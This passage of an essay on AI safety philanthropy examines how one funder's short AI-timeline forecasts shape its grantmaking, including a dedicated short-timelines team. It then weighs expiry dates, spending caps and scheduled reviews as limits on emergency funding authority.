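Coefficient Giving's AI forecast already affects what it funds. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one of its grantmaking teams says it has put more effort into creating new organizations as its timelines have shortened. Founders who want Coefficient Giving's money have a reason to plan for the same timelines. The forecast may also affect funding outside AI. The commentary *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* argues that short AI timelines and AI wealth now determine budgets for bednets and vaccination incentives.

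The head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grantmaking is uncertain about timelines and thinks most of the work is worth doing even if they are long. That makes the bet less extreme, unless the leadership becomes much more confident in an early date.

### Coefficient Giving's short-timelines team

Cotton-Barratt recommended separate efforts for early and late AI rather than a single strategy for both. Coefficient Giving has done something similar by setting up Claire Zabel's team alongside its other AI teams, which are organized by theme and hedge across timelines.

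Coefficient Giving's 2025 hiring page, *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*, describes a team looking for projects that would help if transformative AI arrived before most of the people who need to respond understood how fast AI was progressing. One example task was to send a proposal to 15 leading experts and redraft it after hearing their views, so even a team with strong reason to hurry expected to consult widely.

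By 2026 the team could do research, start organizations, recruit people for important jobs and work with for-profit companies, as well as make grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*. The team takes on projects that the organization's other teams don't sufficiently cover.

Having a separate team is a sensible hedge. The organization can expand or close it without changing how the other teams work, and the thematic teams can keep funding projects that need ten years. But the same leaders oversee all the teams and decide how to divide the money. The hiring pages don't give the team's budget, so outsiders can't tell how large the bet on short timelines is. Coefficient Giving may not have known either. Another example task on the 2025 page was to write a memo on how much of its catastrophic risk work was betting on short timelines, and how it could bet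 more or less on them. Publishing the answer would help other funders see what to hedge against.

### Limits on emergency authority

A field that centralizes funding decisions to act quickly in an emergency can try to keep the arrangement from becoming permanent by setting an expiry date, limiting the share of funding it covers, or scheduling reviews.

An expiry date makes emergency authority much easier to justify. In the example with two and ten years left, suppose an expiry date reduced the long-run harm from 10% to 3%. With equal leverage in both scenarios, the probability at which centralized funding breaks even would fall from 40% to 17%. Anyone who wants central control only for an emergency therefore has good reason to support an expiry date.

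But the emergency may look just as serious when the date arrives. Suppose Kokotajlo's forecast is right and nothing has happened by January 2029. The 35% he gave to the next presidential term is then 35 out of the remaining 72, or 49%, so the case for renewing the authority would look stronger than it did at the start. If nothing had happened by January 2033 either, the chance for the following term would still be 35%. New evidence would change these figures, but a funder could renew its emergency authority for more than a decade without changing its forecast.

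Renewing the central funder's authority should therefore require more than another forecast of short timelines. The funder could be required to show that it decided faster than others and turned down few good projects that others went on to fund. Its donors or other funders should judge this, since few people vote to end their own authority. A brief automatic extension would prevent the authority from expiring during a crisis.

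A limit on emergency spending, set as a fixed share of the budget, works from the first day. If a funder uses emergency authority only for projects aimed at early AI, the logarithmic rule gives a starting point for the limit. With a 25% chance of early AI and equal stakes, the limit would be 25% of the money. If the future is worth 54% more when AI comes later, as in MacAskill's comparison of 2035 with 2027, the limit falls to 18%. A limit set in 2026 could be far too low if AI were clearly about to arrive, so someone outside the emergency team would need the power to raise it.

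Scheduled reviews are the easiest limit on a central funder to adopt, but also the easiest to ignore. After one year, reviewers could check how quickly the funder made decisions and which proposals it rejected, but it would usually be too early to judge the research. The review would restrain the funder only if reviewers could cut its budget or return decisions to other people.

No AI safety funder appears to have publicly adopted any of these limits for emergency authority. Coefficient Giving may have internal ones, but it doesn't mention an end date, a fixed share or a scheduled review when it describes its short-timelines team and faster approvals. It advertised the team's chief of staff job as permanent, which is ordinary wording for a job but doesn't suggest a temporary arrangement.

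Some funders have similar limits for other reasons. SFF gives its speculation grantmakers fixed budgets, and Lightcone Commons refills a direct grantor's budget after evaluators judge the grants. These rules apply to people with a few hundred thousand dollars to give, while funders with hundreds of millions have no comparable limits.

The largest donors may not dominate funding indefinitely. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she and Moskovitz were approaching a spend-down rate, which means giving money away fast enough to use up their fortune over time. Until the money ran out, though, the same source would be making larger grants each year.
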